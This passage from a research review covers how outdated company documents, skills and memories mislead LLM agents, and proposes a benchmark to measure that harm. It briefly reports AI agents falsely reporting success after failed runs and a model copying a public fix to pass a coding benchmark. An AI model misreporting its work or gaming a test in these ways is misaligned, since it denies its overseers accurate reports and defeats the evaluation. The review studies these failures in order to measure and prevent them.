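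The half-life would have to be lengthened to nearly two years for a year-old policy to rank first, and the policy would then also outrank a chat message announcing a real change. For any given settings, the formula ranks the same document first in every row of the refund table.

Xu tested SmartVector on 60 made-up policy topics, each with four successive versions. Some topics also had a false rumor in a recent Slack message. The table shows how often the top result was right.

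| Method | All questions | Latest value | Value on a past date | Latest value, with a rumor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 31.2% | 50.0% | 1.7% | 61.9% |
| Similarity and time | 66.7% | 60.0% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Similarity and confidence | 36.9% | 58.3% | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| All four signals | 61.7% | 53.3% | 70.0% | 61.9% |

SmartVector roughly doubled overall accuracy, but almost all of the gain came from questions about past dates, where ordinary similarity search cannot use the date. It correctly answered 41 more of those questions, 2 more about latest values, and no more of those involving a rumor. Using only similarity and time worked better than the full method in every category. When Xu tuned the weights on half of the questions, the best setting gave confidence a weight of zero.

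The rumor result is based on very few questions. The paper reports 18, but the percentages match 13 and 15 correct answers out of 21. A difference of two questions could easily be due to chance.

Every Slack message in the benchmark is false, so it also favors methods that distrust chat. A formula that ignored chat would not score worse on the benchmark, but it would miss the real change in the first row of the refund table. Xu wrote both the method and the test, generated the topics from 20 templates and used one random seed. Xu acknowledges that real documents are messier and that an expert's Slack message may be more reliable than a wiki page.

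A weighted sum also lets a strong score on one signal make up for a very weak score on another. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes an industrial search system that scores source, time and factual reliability separately and uses the lowest of the three scores. Such a system might reject the chat message because of its source and the old policy because of its age. The agent would then have no clear answer, which may be the right outcome if it asks someone.

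### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

The best argument for fixed precedence rules is that people can predict and check them. A model's own judgment can depend on text order, repetition and irrelevant dates, and it varies between models. In permission conflicts, Llama 3.3 70B followed the skill 97% of the time and GPT-OSS 28%, so a company that switched models could change what its agent does without permission. A narrow rule can also work very well, as did the sentence telling coding agents to prefer existing code to the instruction file.

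But a rule's reliability depends on the accuracy of the labels it uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, compared rules for deciding which claims enter a memory that several agents share. One rule admitted only fresh, uncontradicted claims from authoritative sources. A model answering from the memory built under that rule gave the false answer 6–9% of the time, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that let it answer regularly.

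When the researchers labeled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register document, that rate rose from 0% to 70%. Majority voting failed even without a false label. When a second source repeated a false claim word for word, the model gave the false answer 88% of the time, compared with 95% when every claim was admitted. An outdated policy poses a similar problem for a rule that trusts official sources, because its official label is genuine but no longer a good reason to follow it.

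Case-by-case judgment can use details that a general rule ignores. "The limit is $250 from today, approved by finance" is much stronger evidence than "I heard the limit is going up". The right way to resolve a conflict also depends on its type. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates outdated information, such as an old count of the countries that recognize same-sex marriage, from differences of opinion, such as whether unlimited vacation benefits employees. The newest source is a good guide when information is outdated, but not when opinions differ.

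*ConflictRAG* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first classifies the conflict, then prefers the newest source for changes over time and presents every view for matters of opinion. For contradictory facts it weighs authority, recency and three other criteria. This is more flexible than a single rule, but the refund example could count as either a change over time or a factual contradiction. The agent would have to classify it before determining whether anything had changed.

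The evidence favors fixed rules for conflicts a company can settle in advance, and having the agent check or ask about the rest. For example, a company could decide that a notice from a policy's owner replaces the policy file, and have the software verify who sent it. Permissions probably need their own rule. Pandey argues that the more restrictive instruction is the safer default for irreversible actions, since an agent can usually act later but often can't undo what it has done. But during an outage, following an outdated ban on restarting a server could do more damage than restarting it.

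## Ways for an agent to detect outdated material

Rules for choosing between conflicting sources only help when an agent has two to compare. A search often returns only one page, so the agent needs another sign that the page no longer applies. That sign can come from the page's text and date, from a record of what replaced it, or from a test of whether the things it describes still exist.

False alarms also reduce accuracy, because an agent that discards a current page falls back to its no-retrieval baseline, which is close to zero for a company's private facts.

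### Asking the model to judge a document

The simplest check is to show the model a document, its date and today's date, and ask whether the advice still applies. Ahmed and colleagues did this with the current and outdated versions of their 87 medical recommendations, one at a time. The model had to answer "current", "superseded" or "uncertain".

| Model | Document shown | "Current" | "Superseded" | "Uncertain" |
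|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Current | 86 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-7B | Outdated | 10 | 1 | 76 |
| Llama-8B | Current | 48 | 39 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | Outdated | 0 | 87 | 0 |

Llama-8B caught every outdated document but also rejected 45% of the current ones. Qwen-7B almost never labeled a document superseded, but its "uncertain" label was still a useful warning. A program that discarded everything Qwen-7B did not label current would remove 77 of the 87 outdated documents and only one current document. In the earlier break-even calculation, a filter this accurate would raise Qwen-7B's break-even share from 47% to about 89%, assuming the filter's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions.

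That estimate is probably too optimistic for a company's documents. Later guidance had replaced every old recommendation in the test, so a model could do well just by labeling anything with an old date "uncertain". It might give the same label to an old company rule that is still in force.

The models' judgments also had little connection with their answers. Under a separate prompt with an instruction to follow the document, Qwen-7B failed on 36 of the 49 questions (73%) whose outdated document it had labeled uncertain, which is close to its 75% failure rate on all 51 questions in that condition. Llama-8B failed on 35 of 53 questions, although it had labeled all 53 documents superseded.

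The design partly explains this, because the models did not see their own labels when they answered. A company could withhold any document that fails the check, or include the label in the second prompt, but Ahmed and colleagues tested neither.

### Ranking by date

Search software can also use dates to decide which documents the model sees. The re-ranker mentioned earlier takes the four documents most similar to the question and scores each one:

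score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession wording

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions supersession.

Recency can affect ranking less than its weight suggests. If the index covers 1995 to 2025, a document gains only 0.083 points for being five years newer, so the older document still ranks first if its similarity is more than about 0.17 higher.

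The table shows the share of answers that Ahmed and colleagues counted as poisoned when the dates were accurate.

| Questions | Model | Similarity only | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine | Qwen-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

Three of the four reductions are statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned after re-ranking. These shares are not comparable with the earlier poisoning rates. Every condition has 187 saved answers, the same number as the full set of legal and medical questions, so the shares seem to include questions the models would have missed without any documents.

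Without dates, re-ranking helped by 1 to 4 points in three cases and hurt slightly in the fourth, but none of these changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four domains, which is worse than ignoring dates. Dates can be wrong in this way when someone fixes a typo in an old page after a colleague has published its replacement.

In a more idealized test with correct dates, a simple recency rule cut poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude. But the newest document isn't always right, as the refund example shows.

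### Recording what replaced what

When a new fact arrives, a store can record which old fact it replaces, so the model doesn't have to infer this later. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, which does this with a fixed rule instead of a model's judgment. MemStrata reduces a statement to a subject, a relation and an object, so "the service runs on port 8000" becomes (service, port, 8000).

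When the software receives the statement "the service runs on port 8080", it finds an existing entry with the same subject and relation but a different object. It ends the old entry's validity interval, links it to the new entry, and returns only the new one in ordinary searches. It keeps the old entry as a historical record.

The rule doesn't use similarity, because similarity can't reliably distinguish a changed fact from a reworded one. In Yadav's labeled pairs of statements, contradictions averaged a cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original, and duplicates averaged 0.800. Changing 8000 to 8080 alters one number, while rewording a fact may alter most of the sentence.

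Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of 20 to 30 changed facts about software projects, such as renamed functions and new settings. A small model answered 95–100% of the questions correctly with MemStrata and 20–47% with ordinary retrieval. Much of this gap arose because the model often declined to answer with ordinary retrieval. When it had to answer, it was correct on 93–100% of questions with MemStrata and 60–85% with ordinary retrieval. It then gave the outdated value for at most 3% of questions with MemStrata and 15–40% with ordinary retrieval. With no memory, the model declined every question, so even ordinary retrieval led to more correct answers.

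The test sentences suited the method because each had a single value that changed. The software recognized about 97% of these replacements but only about 44% in messier text. Yadav left the messier test out of the main results because it had flaws. On 50 questions about project facts that had not changed, MemStrata answered 41 correctly and ordinary retrieval answered 43. An earlier version that also merged similar facts to save space answered only 31, so merging too aggressively can lose useful details.

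The software also has to recognize different names for the same thing. In Murshed's test with short names, described earlier, a matcher comparing three-letter sequences raised current@1 from 16.9% to 71.4%. Applying the matcher to the question as well raised the score to 83.1%, about the same as for a system that was always given the correct matches between stored statements about the same fact. The matcher needed a list of full names, so a company would need a list of the full names of its systems and policies.

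Letting a model decide what to delete is riskier. Murshed reimplemented ERASE, a method that asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts most similar to a new statement. With Qwen2.5 14B, the method deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts tested, the search results no longer contained any version of the fact.

The newest statement can be wrong even when the matching is perfect. In the refund example, if the $250 limit is only for business customers and the software leaves out that condition, it will wrongly retire the $100 limit for everyone else.

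Leaving some conflicts open reduces the risk of wrongly replacing stored information. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares a rule-based resolver with a store that always accepts the latest statement. The resolver cut wrong replacements by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but it decided fewer cases. *MoM* (2026) tests 140 cases in which two reports put an object in different places, with no clue which is right. A system that recorded the conflict and resolved it after a later check was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a store that just kept all the reports.

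### Following the effects of a change

When a fact goes out of date, conclusions based on it may also be wrong. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks these effects through recorded links between memories. For example, an agent might store that a hotel has rooms on January 10, recommend the hotel for that reason, and plan a trip around the recommendation. If the hotel then sells out, both the recommendation and the trip plan may be wrong.

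The software marks the old availability as superseded, then follows the links and marks the recommendation as needing verification and the plan as historical. A note about a similar hotel stays active because no link connects it to the change.

On 300 questions, this system made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. But most of the gain came from another part of the system, which checks whether the question itself contains an outdated assumption and, if so, adds the old and new facts to the prompt. On the 100 questions with such an assumption, removing this check raised errors from 3 to 50.

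Turning off the cascade through the links raised the total number of errors from 3 to 11, which is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six stored memories, and the model received up to five entries, so these usually included the new fact anyway. The cascade might matter more in a large store.

The system retrieved 83% of the valid evidence, compared with 88% for the best alternative, which could return more entries. It also needs up to one extra model call per question. The biggest obstacle for a company is creating the links, which the benchmark supplied. Someone would have to record, for example, that an onboarding guide depends on the VPN policy, or a model would have to work it out. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model could do this.

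Both this system and MemStrata keep the old text. A method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. Companies also need to answer such questions, for instance to check whether a refund paid last year followed the rules at the time.

### Testing what a document depends on

The methods so far compare documents with one another or with a date. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a skill with the outside world. Its system, SkillGuard, lists the package versions, web addresses, settings and similar details in the skill. A language model then labels each one as operational (the skill depends on it) or incidental. SkillGuard checks only the operational ones.

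For example, a skill for producing monthly reports might use a package called reportkit. If the package's developers withdraw release 2.3, nobody can install that release any more.

| Text in the skill | Label | Simple probe | SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment, "written with reportkit 2.3" | Incidental | Alert | No alert |
| The command `pip install reportkit==2.3` | Operational | Alert | Alert |

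The simple probe flags the comment even though changing it would not affect the skill. When SkillGuard has a list of known changes, it reports a problem only if the label is operational, the type of change fits (here, a version) and the old value matches the text. Without a list, it checks public sources such as package registries and tests whether web addresses still work.

Fan and colleagues built the DriftBench benchmark with 281 changes that affect a skill and 599 cases that should not trigger an alert, such as a reformatted file or a new version number in a comment. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on those 599 cases, while simple probes had a false-positive rate of 40%.

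A checker must find real changes as well as avoid false alarms, because one that never raises an alert would have no false alarms. Comparing the old and new text also produced no false alarms but found only 30% of the changes. SkillGuard found 76% with the best of five models (32 of 42 changes, a small sample) and 24% with the worst. In a simulation, running the whole skill in a test environment found every change with no false alarms, but that requires a complete working copy of the environment.

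SkillGuard did less well on 49 real skills without a list of known changes. It flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly (86%). It missed 10 of the 22 outdated skills, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a skill is current. On review, Fan and colleagues decided that the two false alarms were real changes too, but they kept the 86% figure. One was a documentation address that redirected to a new page, which would rarely stop an agent from doing its job.

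SkillGuard is best at finding dead addresses and changed versions, which often produce an error when an agent runs into them. Coding agents in the earlier experiments recovered from nearly all the dead paths, so catching such faults in advance may mostly save time. SkillGuard was less reliable at finding changes to data formats (3 of 5) and login methods (2 of 3), which may be harder for an agent to work around.

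Checking a skill against public sources can wrongly flag it as outdated when it is correct for the older release on a company's server, so the agent should check against the installed version wherever possible.

A stale skill is much easier for a model to repair when the alert identifies the assumption that failed. Fan and colleagues found that a model fixed the skill in 2 of 20 cases when told only that it was stale, compared with 25 of 32 when told which assumption had failed.

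Finding every outdated line is harder, even with a complete record of the change. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the code changes from 105 software releases and asked them to update skills written for the previous release. A typical set of skills had 92 outdated lines.

MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of them, but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were outdated. The F1 score combines these two measures, and it ranged from 29.9% to 69.7% across the agents. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which skill files were affected raised the average F1 score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the problem.

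### Changes after the agent has read a file

A document can also go out of date while an agent is working. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a file that says orders of $100 or more get free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to $50. When asked about a $60 order, the agent says the order doesn't qualify, because its context still contains the old number.

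The Concord system records which file each piece of text in the context came from. When a file changes, Concord corrects small differences directly in the context. If the change is larger, it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions. They altered a fact in a file, let the agent read it, and then restored the original. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

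| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent got an alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to view the differences before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord updated the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An alert was useful mainly if the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. Concord also used fewer tokens than leaving the old text in place.

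The perfect scores come from a small, controlled test in which every change passed through a tool that Concord monitors. The prototype would miss an edit that a person made in an ordinary text editor. It also doesn't revise the agent's summaries, plans or decisions. If the agent had already written "orders under $100 pay for shipping" in its plan, that line would remain after Concord corrected the number. Updating that line would require dependency links like those in Wang and colleagues' system.

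### What each check needs from the organization

| Check | What the organization must supply | A fault it can miss or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the document | A date on each document | Rejecting an old rule that is still in force |
| Ranking by date | Accurate dates for the content | Preferring a recent mistake |
| Supersession record | Consistent names, and updates in the right order | Retiring a rule that still applies to some customers |
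| Links between documents | A record of what depends on what | Missing an effect that nobody linked |
| Testing assumptions | Access to the systems a document describes | Missing a procedure that still runs but is no longer right |
| Tracking changes in a session | Notice of changes to each source | Leaving an old plan in place |

Asking the model whether material is outdated is the easiest check to set up, but the results above give little reason to rely on it alone. Stated end dates worked almost perfectly with larger models, though someone has to record them when a rule changes.

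Outdated material is easier to detect in software teams because much of what they write about can be tested. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) recommends that they set up alerts for changes to the skills they copy, regularly check the paths and versions mentioned in them, and test any bundled scripts. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) reports that many skills still lack instructions for checking results. A refund policy can't be tested this way, so its owner would have to supply the dates it is valid or a link to its replacement.

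None of these checks reliably catches a document that was wrong from the start, such as a new policy with a typo in the refund limit. Its date is recent, nothing has replaced it, and there may be no other system to compare it with.

Checking for a newer version or for dead addresses also fails when a rule changes without a written record and the old procedure still works. For example, a team might agree in a meeting to retire a deployment script that still runs. The runbook for that script has no newer version, and every address in it still responds. An agent would need to hear about the decision from someone on the team.

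## What a benchmark of this failure would need

No published benchmark appears to measure whether outdated organizational documents make an agent's decisions worse than they would be with no documents. Many benchmarks test part of the problem, and their results show what a complete test would need to include.

### A run without the documents

The best evidence for including a no-retrieval condition comes from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on small calendar, task and mail services. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is named `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. An agent completed one task and then got a similar one, on either the same version or the other. In a third condition, it got only the second task.

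The services accepted outdated calls without an error. When an agent wrote `attendees` after the change, it got an acknowledgement, but the calendar stored an event with no participants. The agent then told the user that the event was scheduled. The experiments with coding agents did not include outdated instructions that still seem to work.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning. For example, it listed priorities from 1 to 4 without stating which was highest. Agents succeeded in 100% of tasks with valid experience, 63% with no experience and 23% with outdated experience. Outdated experience therefore lowered success by 40 points compared with no experience, but comparing it only with valid experience would suggest a loss of 77 points.

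Outdated memory can also be better than none. When the second task needed a fact from the first, such as who is on a review panel, agents without memory succeeded only 3–10% of the time. Agents with outdated memory did better, though they lost much of the benefit of valid memory.

A benchmark also needs the conditions with current, mixed and irrelevant documents described earlier.

### Real documents and independent labels

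*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice that a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date. For example, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. Each of the 400 scenarios has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and one asks for something that depends on it, such as a commute plan.

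Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the best of nine models without a separate memory system. When both remarks concerned the same fact, it correctly answered 92% of the direct questions but only 30% of the questions that contained a false assumption. A benchmark with only direct questions about whether something is outdated would therefore miss many failures.

The labels are less convincing. Language models wrote the scenarios, which people reviewed and edited. In one example, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on vacation. The benchmark also has no test without memory. An assistant that knew nothing about the user might suggest several ways to commute, which would be safer than recommending a bicycle to someone with a broken leg.

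Labels from an independent record avoid much of this uncertainty. Murshed took them from Wikidata. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, took them from the index where the publisher of internet standards records which documents replace others. They also tried Indian rooftop-solar rules, using AI to draft the labels and extract the record of amendments. That answer key failed their quality checks, so they based none of their main results on it.

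### No wording that reveals the outdated version

If an old document is marked "[OUTDATED]", a system can choose correctly by reading the label. When Yadav removed such a label from an earlier test, one baseline's accuracy fell by 14 points and another's by 18, while his own method's fell by only 4. He therefore recommends that the old and new versions have identical text except for the changed value, with no words such as "legacy" or "previous".

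Other clues to which document is current are easy to miss. When ordinary retrieval had to answer in Yadav's tests, it gave the outdated value for 35–40% of questions about functions, settings and web addresses, but for only 15% of questions about package versions. He attributes the difference to a lucky guess that the higher version number is newer. Shah and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned a replacement, but two of their new documents still named the old document in the title.

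Real pages sometimes have warnings, and a company would want to know whether those warnings work. The benchmark should test this separately by adding a warning to some copies of the same page.

### Cases where the newest source is wrong

If the newest source in a benchmark is always right, an agent can score well by always choosing it, but that rule would fail in the refund example. On StaleBench, for instance, a program that found every sentence with the right name and put the latest one first ranked the current answer first for 99.6% of questions.

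*MMEnterprise-Bench* is harder to solve with such a rule because some questions ask about earlier versions. It has 1,613 questions about 7,140 messages, emails, slides and other records from 30 simulated projects. In one project, a deadline moves from September 1 to September 2. When asked what the deadline was just before the change, a model gave the new date.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten models tested, correctly answered 36.3% of questions about conflicting sources and 32.5% of those about changes over time when given 10 retrieved records. With 50 records, it answered about 55% of each type correctly. Many errors with 10 records were probably search failures, since the search found only 41.3% of the necessary evidence. The main results don't include a test without records, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which graded the answers, was also one of the ten models tested.

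A benchmark about actions also needs cases where a newer document is mistaken, doesn't apply yet or covers only some customers.

### Unequal costs, questions and side effects

Accuracy scores weight all errors equally. With 10 records, GPT-5.6 Sol had higher overall accuracy than Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.6% to 47.6%), but Gemini recognized 87.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, Gemini could be the better choice.

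The benchmark should let an agent ask questions or stop, and reward it for doing so when it lacks the information to act. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) provides a simulated user who can answer questions, and *LegacyWorld* (2026) gives agents an explicit way to stop safely. Each question should lower the score slightly, or an agent that always asks will look better than it is.

Checking only the final result can also miss serious mistakes. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must always keep at least $20. Paying out the full $60 breaks that rule even if a later refund restores the balance. The benchmark's 50 tasks are based on a payments company's procedures and include outdated guidance. Programs check whether the agent reached the goal, followed the rules at each step and left protected records alone. Qwen3.8-27B reached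 the goal in 42.0% of runs but passed all the checks in only 32.7%. For Claude Opus 5, both figures were 64.0%.

Too many checks can make trivial faults look important. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs that had perfect scores on another benchmark. But it gives two examples, and the far more common one, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, often does no harm. The checks should cover steps that could cause damage or hide it.

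A benchmark also needs to check an agent's final report. Xu and colleagues found that, with complete documentation, agents given outdated experience reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs. Telling agents to check the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success from 46% to 91%, but they made more than twice as many model calls as agents given valid experience. A benchmark should therefore also report effort, such as the number of model calls.

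### Whether a model can grade the answers

Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge. Shah and colleagues tested how well four models judged whether an answer cited a document that was no longer in force. The test used 48 replaced internet standards. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents, and in some conditions a line from a record of replacements.

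When the record was correct, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about the same as a simple program that looks up the answer in the record. Deleting half of the links then left 24 replaced documents listed as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
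|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it could still see both documents. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" wording, the judge didn't raise any objection.

The warning helped three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing standards that later ones had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly marked eight of these standards as replaced when given the warning, and none without it.

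A high catch rate can also be misleading. In an earlier trial, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 errors but objected to 43 of 48 answers that cited the same old documents on dates when those documents were still in force.

The test covered only one collection, in which a new standard often repeats the old one's title and much of its abstract. Company policies may be harder to match. None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026.

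The results suggest using a program to grade anything that has a known answer, such as which command the agent ran or what state the system ended up in. A model judge is more useful for free text, such as whether the agent warned the user about the old page. When the judge itself is tested, it should get credit only for giving the right reason, and the test set should include correct answers. The grading prompt used by Wang and colleagues usefully separates whether an answer is correct from whether it treats outdated information as current, and it doesn't penalize using an old fact to answer a question about the past.

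Grading programs also need testing. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) planted 48 errors in parts of tasks that should have stayed the same. Its grading program caught all 48 and passed all 48 matching error-free cases.

### What existing tests lack

The table compares existing tests with these requirements. Under "Real outdated material", "Partly" means the material is based on real documents or software but has been rewritten or altered.

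| Test | Condition without the material | Real outdated material | Newest source sometimes wrong | Credit for asking or declining | Checks on steps or side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STALE | No | No | No | No | No |
| MMEnterprise-Bench | No | No | Partly, in questions about the past | Yes | No |
| BizAgentBench | No | Partly | Yes | Partly, as some tasks require asking | Yes |
| Experience Rot | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
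| StaleBench | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| KC-Bench | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SkillShift-Bench | No | Partly | No | No | Partly, counts steps |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

DriftBench is not in the table because it tests whether a checker detects changes, not what agents do.

Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment comes closest for agents, but it covers only three outdated lines, never shows the old and new versions together, and includes no old command that still works.

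### A worked example

This invented test item fills those gaps. A company has moved its checkout service to new servers, but the finance team's reports still use a copy on the old ones. After a faulty release, an engineer asks the agent to roll checkout back to the previous release.

The old runbook reads, "To return checkout to its previous release, run `./rollback.sh checkout`." The new one differs only in the command, which is `shipctl rollback checkout`. The old command still runs and prints "rollback complete", but it changes only the old servers. Customers keep getting the faulty release, and the finance reports now depend on the wrong version.

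Neither page tells the agent to check the result, which matters because agents copy such steps. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task and included a check, agents succeeded 88% of the time after a change, compared with 46% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves.

The item has five conditions, or arms:

| Arm | Pages the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Current | New rollback runbook and a page about log files |
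| Outdated | Old rollback runbook and the page about log files |
| Both | New and old rollback runbooks |
| Irrelevant | The page about log files and one about renewing certificates |

Every arm with documents has two pages of similar length, and half the runs reverse the page order. The prompt is the same in all five arms and doesn't tell the agent to follow the pages. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the system, with the clock set to the same date.

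The agent can:

- list the available commands and read their help text;
- see which servers receive customer traffic and which release each one runs;
- view a page's edit history;
- run either rollback command;
- ask the on-call engineer, who gives a fixed answer;
- hand the task over without changing anything.

An agent without a runbook can find the right command by comparing the servers. At the end, the agent must report one of "done", "not done" or "needs a person", so a program can check whether the report is true.

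| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Checkout returns to the previous release and nothing else changes | 1 |
| The same result, after asking the engineer | 0.5 |
| The agent hands over the task without changing anything | 0 |
| The agent changes the wrong servers, then repairs them and completes the rollback | −1 |
| The agent changes the wrong servers and reports that the task is not done | −4 |
| The agent changes the wrong servers and reports success | −9 |

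Suppose that in ten runs without documents, the agent completes the rollback three times and hands over the task seven times. With the outdated runbook, it completes the rollback six times, hands over the task twice, and in the other two runs changes the wrong servers but reports success. The outdated runbook raises the success rate from 30% to 60% but lowers the average score from 0.3 to −1.2. The points depend on what each outcome would cost a company, so the benchmark should also publish the number of runs with each outcome.

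A second item uses the same documents but reverses the right answer. The move is planned for next month, and someone has published the new runbook early. Customers still use the old servers, so the old command is correct. An agent that always follows the newest page passes the first item and fails the second, while one that checks where the traffic goes can pass both.

### How many items the benchmark needs

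Each task runs with and without the outdated document, so the comparison is paired. Tasks with the same outcome in both arms reveal nothing about the difference. The calculation therefore depends on d, the share of tasks whose outcome changes, and D, the drop in the success rate that the benchmark should detect. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size) at the 5% significance level, the number of items is about

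n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − D²))² / D²

Suppose the outcome changes on 20% of items, with 12.5% getting worse and 7.5% getting better. That is a 5-point drop, so d is 0.20 and D is 0.05:

n = (0.877 + 0.373)² / 0.0025 = 625

The number depends strongly on the size of the drop:

| Items that change outcome | Drop to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | about 155 |
| 20% | 5 points | about 625 |
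| 20% | 2 points | about 3,900 |
| 10% | 5 points | about 310 |

A test with 50 tasks, the size of BizAgentBench, could reliably detect only a drop of about 17 points or more if 20% of outcomes changed. Smaller tests can still detect very large effects. Shah and colleagues, with 24 pairs, needed at least six changes, all in the same direction, for a significant result.

Repeating a task shows how consistent an agent is, but it doesn't create a new item. GPT-6 Sol passed 61.3% of BizAgentBench runs but passed all three attempts on only 40.0% of the tasks. The two versions of the rollback item are related, so 625 items in such pairs would provide less information than 625 unrelated ones. Even with one run per arm, 625 items would require 3,125 agent runs.

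### Private documents and the age of the benchmark

Finding 625 real examples would be difficult. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 from public sources, and the most relevant documents are usually private. One alternative is to invent a company, as Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) did in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*. Their company has 530 employees and 39,190 messages, documents and other records. They could publish the data because it was invented, but invented records may not have the mistakes and missing context that make real ones hard to use.

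Zhao and colleagues started from a real company's procedures and rewrote the confidential details, which keeps more of the original rules. They left out material whose meaning or scope they couldn't establish. Any benchmark with fixed answers has to do something similar, but an agent at the company would still encounter that material.

If a benchmark uses public documents, an agent with internet access may find the answer online. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a coding task in which Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded the project's public repository, found the developers' fix and copied it. For a rollback item taken from a public project, the benchmark would need to block access to later versions of that project.

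A reasonable compromise is to publish a set of test items along with the software for building and scoring new ones. Companies could then run the same test on their own documents and share only the results. Outsiders couldn't fully check those results, but they could compare them with results on the published items.

The benchmark will also go out of date. Newer models will have learned the current public rules in training, so they will score higher without documents, which tends to lower the break-even share. A change in measured harm from one year to the next might therefore come from the higher baseline rather than from a change in how models use documents.

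The answer key can become outdated too. StaleBench still treats a person's 2020 team as their current one. Stating the date in each task and freezing the test environment avoid that problem, but published answers may still end up in training data. Choubey and colleagues release their full workflow specifications only on request, to discourage people from tailoring systems to the test.

Adding new items every year would help more. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) already changes its company documents in stages, adding messages, editing pages and archiving policies without listing what changed. A yearly benchmark could keep some old items for comparison and report results by how long ago each rule changed, since models tend to have less information about recent changes.
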